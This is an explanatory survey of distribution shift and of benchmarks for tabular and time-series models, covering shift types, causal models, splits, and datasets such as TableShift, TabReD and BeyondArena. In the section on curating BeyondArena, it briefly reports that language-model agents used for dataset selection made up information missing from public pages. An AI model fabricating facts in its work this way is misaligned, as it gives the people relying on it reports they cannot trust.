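# Benchmarking Robustness to Distribution Shift in Tabular and Time-Series Data

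## What distribution shift is and what a benchmark for it measures

Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and targets in a predictive model's training data and the joint distribution in the data it is used on. A distribution-shift benchmark is a collection of datasets and rules for measuring how well models perform despite that difference. Most of machine learning assumes that training data and future data are drawn independently from a single distribution, which is called the "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) point out in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that the standard theorems bounding a model's error on new data depend on this assumption and give no guarantee when it fails.

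### Tables, time series and domains

A table has one case per row and one feature per column, plus a column for the target, which is the value to predict. Suppose hospital A wants to predict, at discharge, which patients will be back within thirty days. Each row is a hospital stay, and the target is yes or no. The features are of mixed types. Age is a number, the admission code is a category with no natural order, and many laboratory cells are empty because nobody ordered the test. One set of hospital records in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) has 49 such features, including demographics, admission codes, counts of laboratory tests, medication lists and length of stay.

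A time series is a quantity measured repeatedly in order, such as the number of patients A admits each day, and the usual task is to forecast the next values from the earlier ones. The order of the values carries information, unlike the order of rows in an ordinary table. Data streams lie between the two. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) defines a stream as an ordered sequence of rows (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, in which the distribution behind the row at time t may differ from the one behind a later row. Drift is distribution shift that happens over time. It can be abrupt (A replaces its laboratory equipment), gradual (the town ages) or cyclical (influenza comes back every winter).

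Now suppose that A trains its model on stays from 2019 to 2022 and hospital B starts using it in 2025. The place has changed and so has the year. Each hospital, or each hospital in each year, is a domain: a source of data with its own distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark built mostly from images and text, attach a domain label d to every example and write the training data as a mixture,

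P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is that domain's share. The test data are another mixture of the same form with other shares. In-distribution (ID) data are held-out examples from the training domains, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from domains whose training share was zero. B's patients in 2025 are OOD for A's model. Koh and colleagues keep a separate name, subpopulation shift, for test domains that all occur in training but in other proportions; the danger there is that a good average conceals failure on a small group.

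A benchmark's designers choose what counts as a domain. *When to Trust a PFN* divides one dataset by American state, since states differ in their industries and levels of education. It splits another dataset, which includes euro-zone interest rates, at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the features and Y for the target. Their joint distribution factorises in two ways:

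P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

In the pure forms of shift, one factor changes while another stays fixed. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, B's patients are older than A's, but a patient of a given age and condition is just as likely to return to either hospital. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. If Y is a diagnosis, an epidemic can cause this shift by raising the number of pneumonia cases without changing what pneumonia looks like. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. If B phones every patient in the week after discharge, a patient with the same record is less likely to come back.

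The names for types of shift vary between fields. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" or "target shift" for label shift. Some authors use "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X), while much of the data-stream literature uses it for any change in the joint distribution over time.

These categories also overlap. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, in both A and B. If 20% of A's patients have the disease, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the symptom a probability of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%, of having it. If 10% of B's patients have the disease, the probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. The difference in P(Y) therefore changes P(Y|X) as well. Label shift usually includes such a change in the relationship between inputs and target,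 but the change is predictable, and a modeller who knows the new prevalence can correct for it. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) avoids part of the overlap by using "concept shift" only where P(X) stays fixed.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, hold that nearly all real shifts mix the three forms in unknown proportions. For example, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without, fell from 0.794 to 0.717 when it was tested on an outside population. Diabetes was rarer there (13.3% against 18.5%), and the predictors were distributed differently. The definition of a case also changed, because one source confirmed diabetes in a laboratory and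 the other relied on self-reports. The three forms don't cover such differences in measurement, which are common in tabular data.

Such failures can happen even when the columns match. *When Validation Fails* (2025) moved a blood-pressure model from one intensive-care database to another, using only features defined identically in both. The R² (the share of variation that the model explains) fell from 0.214 to −0.115, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The paper concludes that the learned relationships did not hold in the second database. That is plausible, but the drop alone does not prove concept shift, as the worked example below shows.

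A distribution shift does not necessarily reduce a model's accuracy. *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration* (2025) describes a model that was trained on data from several hospitals and kept its accuracy on all operations from 2024, a year excluded from training. Its designers deliberately left out inputs specific to a surgeon or a site.

### The shift gap and the parts of a benchmark

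The basic measurement is the shift gap, which Gardner and colleagues define for one fixed model f as

Δ_Acc = Acc(f, OOD) − Acc(f, ID).

Both accuracies are measured on examples that the model did not see in training; otherwise ordinary overfitting could be mistaken for the effect of a shift. If A's model is right about 85% of unseen patients at A and 78% at B, its gap is −7 percentage points. Forecasting and regression studies use an error measure instead of accuracy, so a harmful gap is positive. A model with a gap of zero can still be inaccurate, as when it guesses by coin toss.

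A performance gap alone also doesn't show what caused it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) held out each hospital in turn and found a gap at four of them, which clinicians would often count against the model. It then scored the model on outside patients who resembled those in the training data. At Hospital 5, the gap remained larger than elsewhere, which suggests a weakness in the model and not just a different mix of patients.

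To turn a single measurement into a benchmark, its designers have to settle five things.

A benchmark's datasets can be real, synthetic, or real with an artificial change. Real datasets contain shifts that occurred in practice, but usually nobody knows exactly what changed. The maker of a synthetic dataset knows what changed but has to argue that the change could happen in practice.

A random split holds out random rows, so it measures only in-distribution (ID) performance. A grouped split holds out whole entities, such as every patient of hospital B. A temporal split holds out everything after a given date. Measuring performance at hospital B in 2025 requires splitting by both group and time, and a random split of hospital A's records would not measure it.

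**Permitted information about the target domain.** In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) distinguish two settings. In domain adaptation, the method may use unlabelled inputs from the target, such as B's patient records without the outcomes. In domain generalisation, it gets nothing from the target. Gardner and colleagues adopt this stricter rule, which excludes much existing work because, as *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes, methods that adapt to a new domain typically need data from it in advance. It is easy to break the rule during tuning, since anyone who picks a model's settings by its score on B has used B's labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to declare such results as "oracle" selection.

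Benchmark designers have to choose a metric, such as accuracy or AUC, and decide how to combine results across domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts the average over domains, which can hide very poor results on many of them, with the worst case. It also proposes a compromise, the error level that a model stays below in, say, 90% of domains.

**Baselines.** Without ordinary, well-tuned models trained in the ordinary way, nobody can tell whether a specialised method has achieved anything.

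### Structural causal models

The synthetic part of this field rests on one mathematical object. A structural causal model (SCM) is a directed graph of variables in which each variable is computed from its direct causes and random noise:

X_i := f_i(causes of X_i, U_i).

The equation that produces one variable is its mechanism. The sign ":=" marks an assignment that runs in one direction, so nobody may rearrange it like ordinary algebra. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use an example with two variables:

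X := N₁
Y := 2X + N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are independent noise terms, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For the hospital, read X as how ill a patient is on arrival and Y as the length of stay, both measured from their averages.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the model, and there are two kinds. One kind fixes a variable's value. Replacing the first line with X := 1, written do(X := 1), gives Y a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. Fixing Y := 2 leaves the distribution of X unchanged, because sending everyone home on the same day does not change how ill they were on arrival. If we only observe Y = 2, however, the expected X is 0.8, because a patient who stayed that long was probably sicker than average.

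The other kind of intervention alters a mechanism but keeps the graph's arrows. Budhathoki and colleagues replace the second line with Y := X³ + N₂. This changes P(Y|X) but not the distribution of X, so it is concept shift. The best predictor under the old mechanism was 2X, and its mean squared error rises from 1 to 8 under the new one. Barboza and colleagues call altering a mechanism a soft intervention and fixing a value a hard one.

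Altering the mechanism of X gives covariate shift, and its effect on error depends on how well the fitted model matches the true mechanism. Let X := 1 + N₁, so that every patient arrives one unit sicker. With the original straight-line mechanism, the predictor 2X is still exactly right and its error stays at 1. Now suppose the true mechanism was the cubic one and the modeller had fitted a straight line. The best line is 3X, with an error of 7, which rises to 35 after the same shift in X. The relationship has not changed, but the line was a tolerable summary of it where the training data lay, and the patients' X values have moved away from there. Attributing a large drop in performance, such as the blood-pressure model's, to covariate shift or concept shift therefore takes further analysis.

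The causal direction between inputs and target gives some guidance on whether to expect covariate shift or label shift. Altitude, for example, affects temperature. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) observes that lifting a thermometer in a balloon changes its reading, whereas heating a place does not normally raise its altitude. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitudes probably differ between the two countries, but the temperature at a given altitude should be much the same, so a model predicting temperature from altitude faces something close to covariate shift. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) makes the general point that covariate shift is a reasonable assumption when the inputs cause the target, and label shift when the target causes the inputs, as a disease causes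 its symptoms. Both conclusions require the mechanism that produces the effect to be independent of the distribution of the cause. Most real tables also contain both causes and effects of the target, so the guidance is rough.

### The models and methods under test

Gradient-boosted trees, usually implemented with XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, have been the standard choice for tabular data for years. The algorithm adds small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Every branch tests a single feature against a threshold. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) argue that these simple splits are why trees handle mixed columns, missing entries and awkward scales well, but each new table needs its own training and tuning.

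A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables, often synthetic, that predicts on a new table without retraining. It takes the labelled rows and the rows to predict as input and returns the answers in one pass. TabFM, from Google Research, has about 400 million parameters and was trained only on tables generated by random SCMs. Such models now lead on ordinary i.i.d. benchmarks but have had more trouble with shift. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the report on a leading model of this type, still ranks tuned and ensembled neural networks first on grouped and temporal splits, although its own model matches them when tables of more than 100,000 rows are excluded. *TabAbax* (2026), another foundation-model report, also describes trees as highly competitive across diverse tabular problems.

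Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) changes the aim of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data at hand. DRO minimises the loss under the worst distribution Q in a chosen neighbourhood U of the training distribution:

min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)].

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, want the ambiguity set U to be consistent with the original data but diverse enough to contain possible future shifts. If U is too small, it excludes hospital B's patients, and if it is too large, the model is trained for hospitals that could not exist. A popular variant, group DRO, gives more weight during training to the domains with the largest errors.

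Domain generalisation methods try to learn what several training domains have in common, in the hope that it also holds in a new one. CORAL trains the network to give its internal features a similar mean and covariance in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. These methods need domain labels and at least two training domains, so hospital A cannot use them on its own records unless it divides those by year or by ward. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets and found that careful ordinary training on the pooled domains did as well as the best domain generalisation methods.

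## Why existing benchmarks cover tables and time series poorly

### What the benchmarks contain

WILDS has ten datasets, none of them tabular or time-series. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) count six WILDS datasets of images, three of text and one of molecules. The images range from camera-trap photographs to satellite pictures, and the text includes product reviews and computer code.

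A year earlier, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) had tried to widen the range with *Shifts*. Their collection has one table, one translation dataset and one dataset of vehicle movements, which is the closest to a time series. The table comes from the weather service of the technology company Yandex and has 10 million rows and 123 weather features. Models train on data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September 2018 and early April 2019, and the final shifted test uses data from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July. For a boosted-tree model predicting air temperature, the root-mean-square error rose from 1.60 °C in-distribution to 2.60 °C on that test. *Shifts 2.0* added brain scans and a table of sensor readings from cargo ships for predicting how much power a ship uses. The ship data come in real and simulated versions.

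Kolesnikov (2023) then built a purely tabular benchmark, *Wild-Tab*, from the weather table and both versions of the ship table, so it has three datasets but only two tasks, neither of them new. The average error was higher out of distribution than in distribution by 28.6% for the weather data, 58.3% for the real ship data and only 6.6% for the simulated ship data. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a simulated table may not reproduce the difficulty of a real one. None of the specialised training methods Kolesnikov tried beat ordinary training by a significant margin.

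Other benchmarks for tables appeared from 2023 on. TableShift (Gardner and colleagues) contains fifteen yes-or-no tasks. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) introduced WhyShift, which is built from census and traffic data. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) focuses on industrial tables that change gradually, and *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) on columns that disappear. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, the largest collection.

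| Benchmark | Year | Data | Datasets or tasks | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS | 2020 | Images, text, molecules | 10 | New domains, changed shares of known domains, or both |
| Shifts | 2021 | Table, text, vehicle motion | 3 | For the table: season and climate |
| Shifts 2.0 | 2022 | Brain scans, table | 2 added | Hospital and scanner; for the table, time and wind speed |
| Wild-Tab | 2023 | Tables | 3, all reused | As in the two rows above |
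| TableShift | 2023 | Tables | 15 | New schools, regions, patient groups and others |
| WhyShift | 2023 | Tables | 7 main settings from 5 datasets | Place, time and one artificial change in age |
| TabReD | 2025 | Tables | 8 | Gradual change over time |
| TabFSBench | 2025 | Tables | 12 | Columns missing at test time |
| BeyondArena | 2026 | Tables | 142 | Later dates or new groups; many tasks have no shift |

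Wild-Time also covers data ordered in time but does not focus on tables, while WOODS consists of time series. Ordinary forecasting benchmarks test models on later values than those they were trained on, so they probably contain some drift, but no one can tell from the dates alone what changed.

### Why suitable data are scarce

Many tables describe people, and researchers can't collect hospital or bank records by crawling the web, the way they have collected pictures and text. Koh and colleagues considered medicine for WILDS and found that privacy laws often prevent sharing. They note that the field generally lacks widely used health-record benchmarks, with the intensive-care database MIMIC a prominent exception. Even when a hospital takes part, the public may not get the data. In Shifts 2.0, the brain scans from Lausanne are not released, so researchers submit their models for scoring instead.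 Sharing remains a problem in *INTENT* (2026), which audits datasets of user events, such as purchases. Three of the five datasets it selects cannot be redistributed.

Malinin and colleagues offer their weather table partly as a substitute for medical and financial data. They argue that it drifts over time and under-represents some climates, much as medical data drift and under-represent some groups of patients. The comparison is reasonable for the inputs but probably weaker for the relationship between inputs and target, because a hospital can suddenly change its discharge policy and weather has no comparable change.

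Public data can also take a lot of work to assemble. Gardner and colleagues built their sepsis task from more than 40,000 files and their task on lead in children's blood from nearly 100. Researchers have to decide how to match the records, what each code means and how to handle missing values, so two careful teams may end up with different tables. This is one reason TableShift includes the software that builds its datasets.

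A benchmark builder also needs to know where and when each row originated. Many public tables lack this information, perhaps because their publishers expected random splits, which don't require it. Even when dates are available, they can be hard to use. The five datasets in *INTENT* all record calendar time, but no single date falls within all five periods, so they cannot share a cut-off.

Combining sources is also difficult because their features differ. The scans in Shifts 2.0 came from different machines at different resolutions, so the researchers interpolated them all to a common grid of one-millimetre cubes. Tabular data has no equivalent step for a laboratory test that one hospital orders and another never does. The usual solution is to keep only the columns that the sources share, which discards information and makes the task less like the one either hospital faces.

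Benchmark builders narrow the choice of datasets further with their own entry rules. Koh and colleagues required a substantial drop in performance and training data from which a model could plausibly learn to cope with the shift. They examined a dataset of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and places, but models trained specifically on the worst-served groups did no better. The shift was therefore not the cause, and they left the dataset out. The second requirement is harder for medical data to meet, because when a hospital abruptly changes how it carries out a procedure, the earlier records may contain nothing from which a model could have anticipated the change. Both rules make sense for comparing training methods, but a benchmark built on them can't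 show how often shifts are harmless or how often models have no way to learn to handle them.

Much of the remaining gap comes from habit. According to *Beyond IID*, the vast majority of earlier tabular benchmarks focused on i.i.d. tasks, often inappropriately. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated leaderboard, restricted its first version to i.i.d. data and postponed temporal, grouped and shifted data. *SelectArena* (October 2026), a feature-selection benchmark, drew its candidate datasets from 73 articles but still excluded any that needed a special split. The stated reason is sound, since randomly splitting such data can leak information and produce invalid scores, but the exclusion removes the tables most needed to study shift.

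### What a picture contains and a row leaves out

The problem may be more than a shortage of data, because Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that methods developed on images will work on tables. In a typical image dataset, people create the labels by looking at the pictures, so the pixels contain most of the information needed to recover the label. A photograph of a cat taken in a new country still shows a cat. In a table, the target is often a real-world outcome whose causes may not be among the columns. For example, a disease may depend on diet, income or housing when the table records only age, weight and blood pressure.

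Let C be such a missing cause. The relationship that a model can learn from X alone is an average over C:

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X, C = c) P(C = c|X).

Suppose that patients with a certain record return to hospital within thirty days 10% of the time if someone cares for them at home and 30% of the time if they live alone. In hospital A, 20% of these patients live alone, so the return rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. In hospital B, 60% live alone, so the rate is 22%. Living alone has the same effect in both hospitals, but P(Y|X) differs between them, so an analyst who sees only the records will find concept shift. If the records included a column for living alone, the same difference would be covariate shift.

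Much of the work on images looks for one model that performs well in every domain. But a model that uses only these records cannot return both 14% and 22% for the same input, so if it is right for A it must be wrong for B. Liu and colleagues suggest finding and collecting the missing variable, or collecting more data from the target. Data augmentation also transfers badly to tables. Image researchers enlarge their training data by altering pictures in ways that don't change the label, such as mirroring them, but Kolesnikov points out that tables lack comparably advanced techniques. Nobody knows in general which changes to a patient's blood pressure leave the diagnosis unchanged.

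Whether the inputs determine the target matters more than whether the data are images or tables, though inputs determine the target less often in tables. Images can also leave the target undetermined. One WILDS task is to predict an area's wealth from satellite images, which surely omit much of what makes people rich or poor. In Shifts 2.0, the guidelines for marking lesions on brain scans vary between hospitals, so similar scans could receive different labels. How often concept shift dominates in practice when the inputs don't determine the target has to be measured.

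### TabReD: what happens when the split follows the calendar

Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 distinct datasets from the academic benchmarks used to compare tabular models. Eleven leaked information about the test answers into the training data, for instance through near-duplicate rows. Thirteen either were synthetic and not properly described or had no traceable source. Another 25 contained data that is not naturally tabular, such as images flattened into rows of numbers. Among the datasets without these faults, 53 had been collected over time and might therefore drift, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it.

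A random split can leak information across time. In the faulty electricity market dataset, for example, if the 10 o'clock row is in the training set and the 11 o'clock row is in the test set, a model can do well by finding the nearest hour, which it could not do for next month. The weather table from Shifts is also among the faulty datasets. It has a proper out-of-distribution test, but researchers commonly split its in-distribution part at random, which causes the same leak.

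TabReD combines four datasets from Kaggle competitions with four new ones from the production systems of a large technology company. The Kaggle datasets cover house prices, insurance purchases, discount offers and loan defaults. The new ones cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, driving times and the weather. The new datasets have between 12.8 and 17 million rows, compared with fewer than 100,000 in most academic tables, although the experiments use random samples of a few hundred thousand. All eight datasets have dates and between 103 and 986 features, whereas most academic tables have fewer than 60 features.

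To isolate the effect of time, the researchers ran several methods on the same data with a temporal split and a random split, using the same training, validation and test set sizes in both. The table below gives each method's average percentage advantage over a plain neural network, and its advantage on an older academic benchmark.

| Method | Academic benchmark | TabReD, random split | TabReD, temporal split |
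|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +2.21 | +2.02 | +0.91 |
| Ensemble of networks with number embeddings | +2.47 | +0.96 | +1.28 |
| TabR, which looks up similar training rows | +1.34 | +0.60 | −2.78 |
| Longer training on altered copies of the data | +1.30 | −0.47 | −1.98 |

A number embedding turns a single numerical feature into several inputs that a network can use more easily. XGBoost has a clear lead with a random split, but with a temporal split it loses more than half its advantage and falls behind the ensemble, and TabR drops below the plain network. These differences are small in absolute terms, but the gains reported for new methods are usually about this size. Scores also generally fall with the temporal split, and they vary more from one random starting point to the next.

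Rubachev and colleagues suspect that boosted trees benefit from leakage across time when the split is random. They suggest that TabR does worse on a temporal split because old rows become less useful for predicting new cases. Both explanations are plausible but untested, and time is not the only influence. Most of TabR's change comes from the weather data alone. When they kept the temporal split but cut each table to its 20 most important features, TabR went from 2.78% below the plain network to 1.09% above it, so the number of columns must explain part of its poor performance.

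Drift also does not always show up as rising error. Errors grew over the test period on the house price and insurance data but fell on the loan default data, possibly because the later outcomes were less noisy. Falling error does not rule out harm from drift, since a model trained on more recent loans might have done better still.

Two methods intended for distribution shift did not improve on the plain network. The researchers tried CORAL, treating successive periods as domains, and a method that retrains the last part of a network on the most recent rows.

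Some of these rankings may depend on how the models were tuned. TabReD follows the common practice of using the later part of the data before the test period for validation. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that choosing the validation rows at random from the pre-test data can improve neural networks considerably under temporal shift. The test rows still have to come later. Rubachev and colleagues acknowledge that TabReD leans towards industry and has no medical, scientific or social data. It often lacks column descriptions, which limits its use for testing language models that read feature names.

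### When the columns themselves change

In every shift discussed so far, the training and test tables have the same columns. Cheng and colleagues study feature shift, in which the columns differ. For example, a sensor that breaks after training removes a column, and a new sensor adds one. A fixed model can ignore a new column, so their benchmark, TabFSBench, tests only the loss of old ones.

For each of twelve public datasets, the benchmark trains a model on all the columns and ranks the columns by their correlation with the target. It then removes columns from the test data in four ways: each column on its own, several starting with the least relevant, several starting with the most relevant, or several at random. Since the model still needs a value for each missing column, the benchmark fills the gap with the column's average or most common category in the training data.

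With 20% of the columns removed, the accuracy of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, fell by an average of 7.6% on yes-or-no tasks, compared with 2.4% for a plain neural network and 2.2% for TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables. With 60% removed, the losses were 26.1%, 10.7% and 5.6%. Across models, the loss grew roughly in line with the importance of the missing columns, and models that did well on complete data also tended to do well on incomplete data. However, a small loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good, because it may have made little use of the missing columns.

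The benchmark is also rather artificial. Cheng and colleagues fill gaps with averages to avoid adding a distribution shift, but a column with the same value in every row has lost its variation and its correlation with other columns. Real columns also tend to go missing in groups. If hospital B has no blood-gas analyser, all the readings from that machine are missing together. Three of the twelve datasets (electricity, eye movements and apparently bike rentals) are also on TabReD's list of leaky datasets. TabFSBench is therefore more useful as evidence that missing columns matter than as a guide to which model copes best in a particular hospital.

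### More datasets, but few new kinds of shift

The supply of data had improved considerably by 2026. *Beyond IID* reviewed 1,128 datasets and kept 142, giving each a random, temporal or grouped split according to its intended use. Tabular deep learning previously had no dedicated benchmark for grouped data. *Beyond IID* does not cover forecasting, so the improvement is almost entirely in tabular data. In November 2026, *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) still described research on shift as concentrated on images and text.

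A benchmark can include thousands of shifts but few kinds of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts, all from one place to another and all drawn from three tables of American census data. The total equals the number of ordered pairs among 51 places, counted once for each table (3 × 51 × 50). These shifts are useful for estimating how much results vary between places, but they can't show what happens when a laboratory changes its equipment or a bank changes its lending rules.

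Dimitriadis and colleagues created new tests from 40 regression datasets. Their program searches for a connected region inside the data that models predict badly when it is left out of training, and uses that region for testing. The process that generates the target stays the same, so all 40 tests are a form of covariate shift. On these tests, a model made of smooth curves lost less performance than LightGBM. This result is useful for understanding how models fill holes in the data, but much less so for concept shift.

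Popular datasets can also lack the same kind of shift. Liu and colleagues took five tables that researchers often use to compare demographic groups. In each, they trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They found little difference between its error and that of the best model for the smaller group. The relationship between inputs and target was largely the same in both groups, so a sixth similar table would probably add little to a benchmark.

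*INTENT* selects datasets differently, in a way that builders of tabular benchmarks could copy. It lists the conditions each dataset provides and excludes candidates that meet every criterion but only duplicate a condition already covered. The resulting collection has only five datasets, no two with the same set of conditions. It is also fragile, because four of the conditions, including a span of several years and a record of what users disliked, each appear in only one dataset.

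## Choosing real tables and splitting them into training and test domains

A good split reproduces the difference between a model's training data and the data it will be used on. A benchmark designer therefore has to decide how the model will be used before choosing a table. That decision guides what data to look for, which domains to hold out, which rows to reserve for testing and how to tune the models.

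### Stating the deployment question

*Beyond IID* shows how the right split depends on the task, using two people who have the same table of payments. Alice wants to know which past transactions were fraudulent so that investigators can follow them up. She should use a random split, because the transactions she has to judge come from the same historical pool as her labelled ones, and a temporal split would make her underestimate her model. A random split requires only that the rows be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. They can still be dependent, as when one thief makes several purchases. Bob wants to stop new fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split. A random split would make him overestimate any model that benefits from seeing later transactions.

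The right split therefore depends on the application as well as the table. Hospital A might use its readmission model to fill in missing outcomes in old records (random split), to assess next year's patients (temporal split) or to help hospital B (grouped split). Next year's patients at A will include people it has treated before, so a realistic temporal split can have the same person on both sides of the cut-off date. Nearly every patient at B will be new, so a test that shares patients with the training data would overstate the model's performance there.

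TableShift, by Gardner and colleagues, and BeyondArena, from *Beyond IID*, have four sources in common but split them differently.

| Records | Held out in TableShift | Split in BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | Applicants with a poor outside credit-risk estimate | Random |
| Hospital stays of diabetic patients | Patients admitted through the emergency room | Random |
| Intensive-care records, for predicting sepsis | Patients in intensive care for more than 47 hours | Grouped |
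| American election surveys | The South | Temporal |

Gardner and colleagues give a good reason to split the election surveys by date. They describe shift as unavoidable in predicting who will vote, because presidential elections are four years apart and politics and the population change in between. They split by region because pollsters often have data from one part of the country and want to know about another, especially during the primaries. Predicting turnout in a later election and in a different region are both real uses of a model, but its score on one is weak evidence of its score on the other.

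### Finding tables that record where their rows came from

The next step is to find data with a column that can serve as the domain label, such as the hospital, state, school or year. Every domain needs enough rows for a reliable score, and the features and target must mean the same thing across domains. Large public surveys often meet these conditions. TableShift's fifteen tasks come from ten sources, including the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, two federal health surveys and records of schoolchildren using a tutoring website.

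Gardner and colleagues required public data with a dictionary of its variables, no simulated values, at least 1,000 rows, at least three features, features of mixed types and a meaningful yes-or-no target. They also required a statistically significant shift gap, a more debatable rule. Some of the public datasets still require credentials, including the election surveys and the intensive-care records, according to TableShift's *Benchmark Datasets*.

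BeyondArena kept only 12.6% of the 1,128 candidate datasets it collected from 21 earlier benchmark studies and from public repositories. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application or had not been published for a prediction task. It also excluded datasets with fewer than 100 training rows, data for forecasting or recommender systems, tasks that every model solves equally well, tasks with ethical problems and tables whose earlier processing had irreversibly leaked information about the test data.

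Duplicates were hard to recognise because, according to *Beyond IID*, people had re-uploaded many datasets under new names without crediting the source, and the votes and medals on Kaggle may encourage them to hide the copying. The curators tried using language-model agents for the selection, but the public pages often lacked the necessary information and the agents made it up. Four people therefore made the decisions by hand, and at least two of them reviewed 51% of the selected datasets. Several of the rules require judgement, so another team would probably have kept a somewhat different set. The curators publish their reasoning for each dataset so others can check it.

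Despite the paper's title, 103 of the 142 datasets have a random split, 21 have a temporal split and 18 have a grouped split. Some of the 103 might still be useful for studying shift. For example, BeyondArena contains three heart-disease tables, from Cleveland, Hungary and Long Beach in California, as separate tasks with random splits. The tables come from the same study, and each has thirteen features and a yes-or-no target. A designer could combine them into one table of 797 rows with location as the domain label, after checking that doctors recorded the features the same way at each location.

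### Random and grouped splits

Random splits are risky when several rows belong to the same entity. Suppose a table has five rows for each patient and the target, such as whether the patient has diabetes, is the same in all five. If a random 20% of the rows go into the test set, each of a test row's four companions has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. The chance that at least one of them is there is

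1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%.

If a patient has rows in both the training and test sets, a flexible model can score well by recognising that patient, which won't help it with new ones. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all of a patient's rows in the same set.

*Beyond IID* tests how much this matters by scoring models with a random split on two datasets that need a grouped split, then comparing the rankings from the two splits using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings have a τ of 1. The values were 0.49 and 0.60. Assuming no ties, the random split reversed about a quarter of the pairs on one dataset and a fifth on the other. It also distorted the raw scores. The paper presents these two datasets as examples, so they don't show how large the effect usually is, but they do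 show that a random split can give the wrong answer about which model is better.

Even with a grouped split, a model can use the column that identifies the group to memorise, for example, each training hospital's average outcome, which doesn't help it predict outcomes at a new hospital. BeyondArena removes this column when rows in the same group can have different targets. Restoring it changed the ranking of the models considerably (τ = 0.43). If the whole group shares one target, such as whether a customer will default, BeyondArena replaces the column with up to fifty summaries of the group's rows, such as averages and latest values. This works only if all of a new customer's rows are available when the model makes its prediction.

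### Choosing which domains to hold out

TableShift has fifteen splits built from public data. For each one, Gardner and colleagues report the shift gap of whichever tuned boosted-tree model, XGBoost or LightGBM, was more accurate on validation data.

| Task: predict... | Held-out domain | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $56,000 or more | New England | −1.25 |
| Unemployment | Adults without a high-school education | −1.28 |
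| Receipt of food stamps | Four south-eastern states | −2.39 |
| Voting | The South | −2.58 |
| Intensive-care stay of over three days | Medicare patients | −3.39 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | −4.36 |
| Diabetes | Everyone except non-Hispanic white people | −4.48 |
| Lead in children's blood | Poor households | −5.12 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Emergency-room admissions | −5.94 |
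| Sepsis in the next six hours | Over 47 hours in intensive care | −6.05 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients | −6.30 |
| Low graduation rate at a college | Six types of college | −11.16 |
| Public health insurance | Disabled people | −14.46 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Applicants with a poor risk estimate | −22.58 |
| Correct answer to a school exercise | Ten schools | −34.49 |

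The median gap is about 5 points. Seven of the fifteen splits divide people by a personal characteristic: race, weight, disability, education, poverty or, in two cases, type of insurance. Gardner and colleagues justify this by noting that data collection often misses certain groups. Health studies have tended to over-represent white Americans, for example, and a disability can make it harder to answer a survey. These problems usually leave a group with too few rows rather than none, so a model trained without a single disabled person faces a more extreme test than most models in use.

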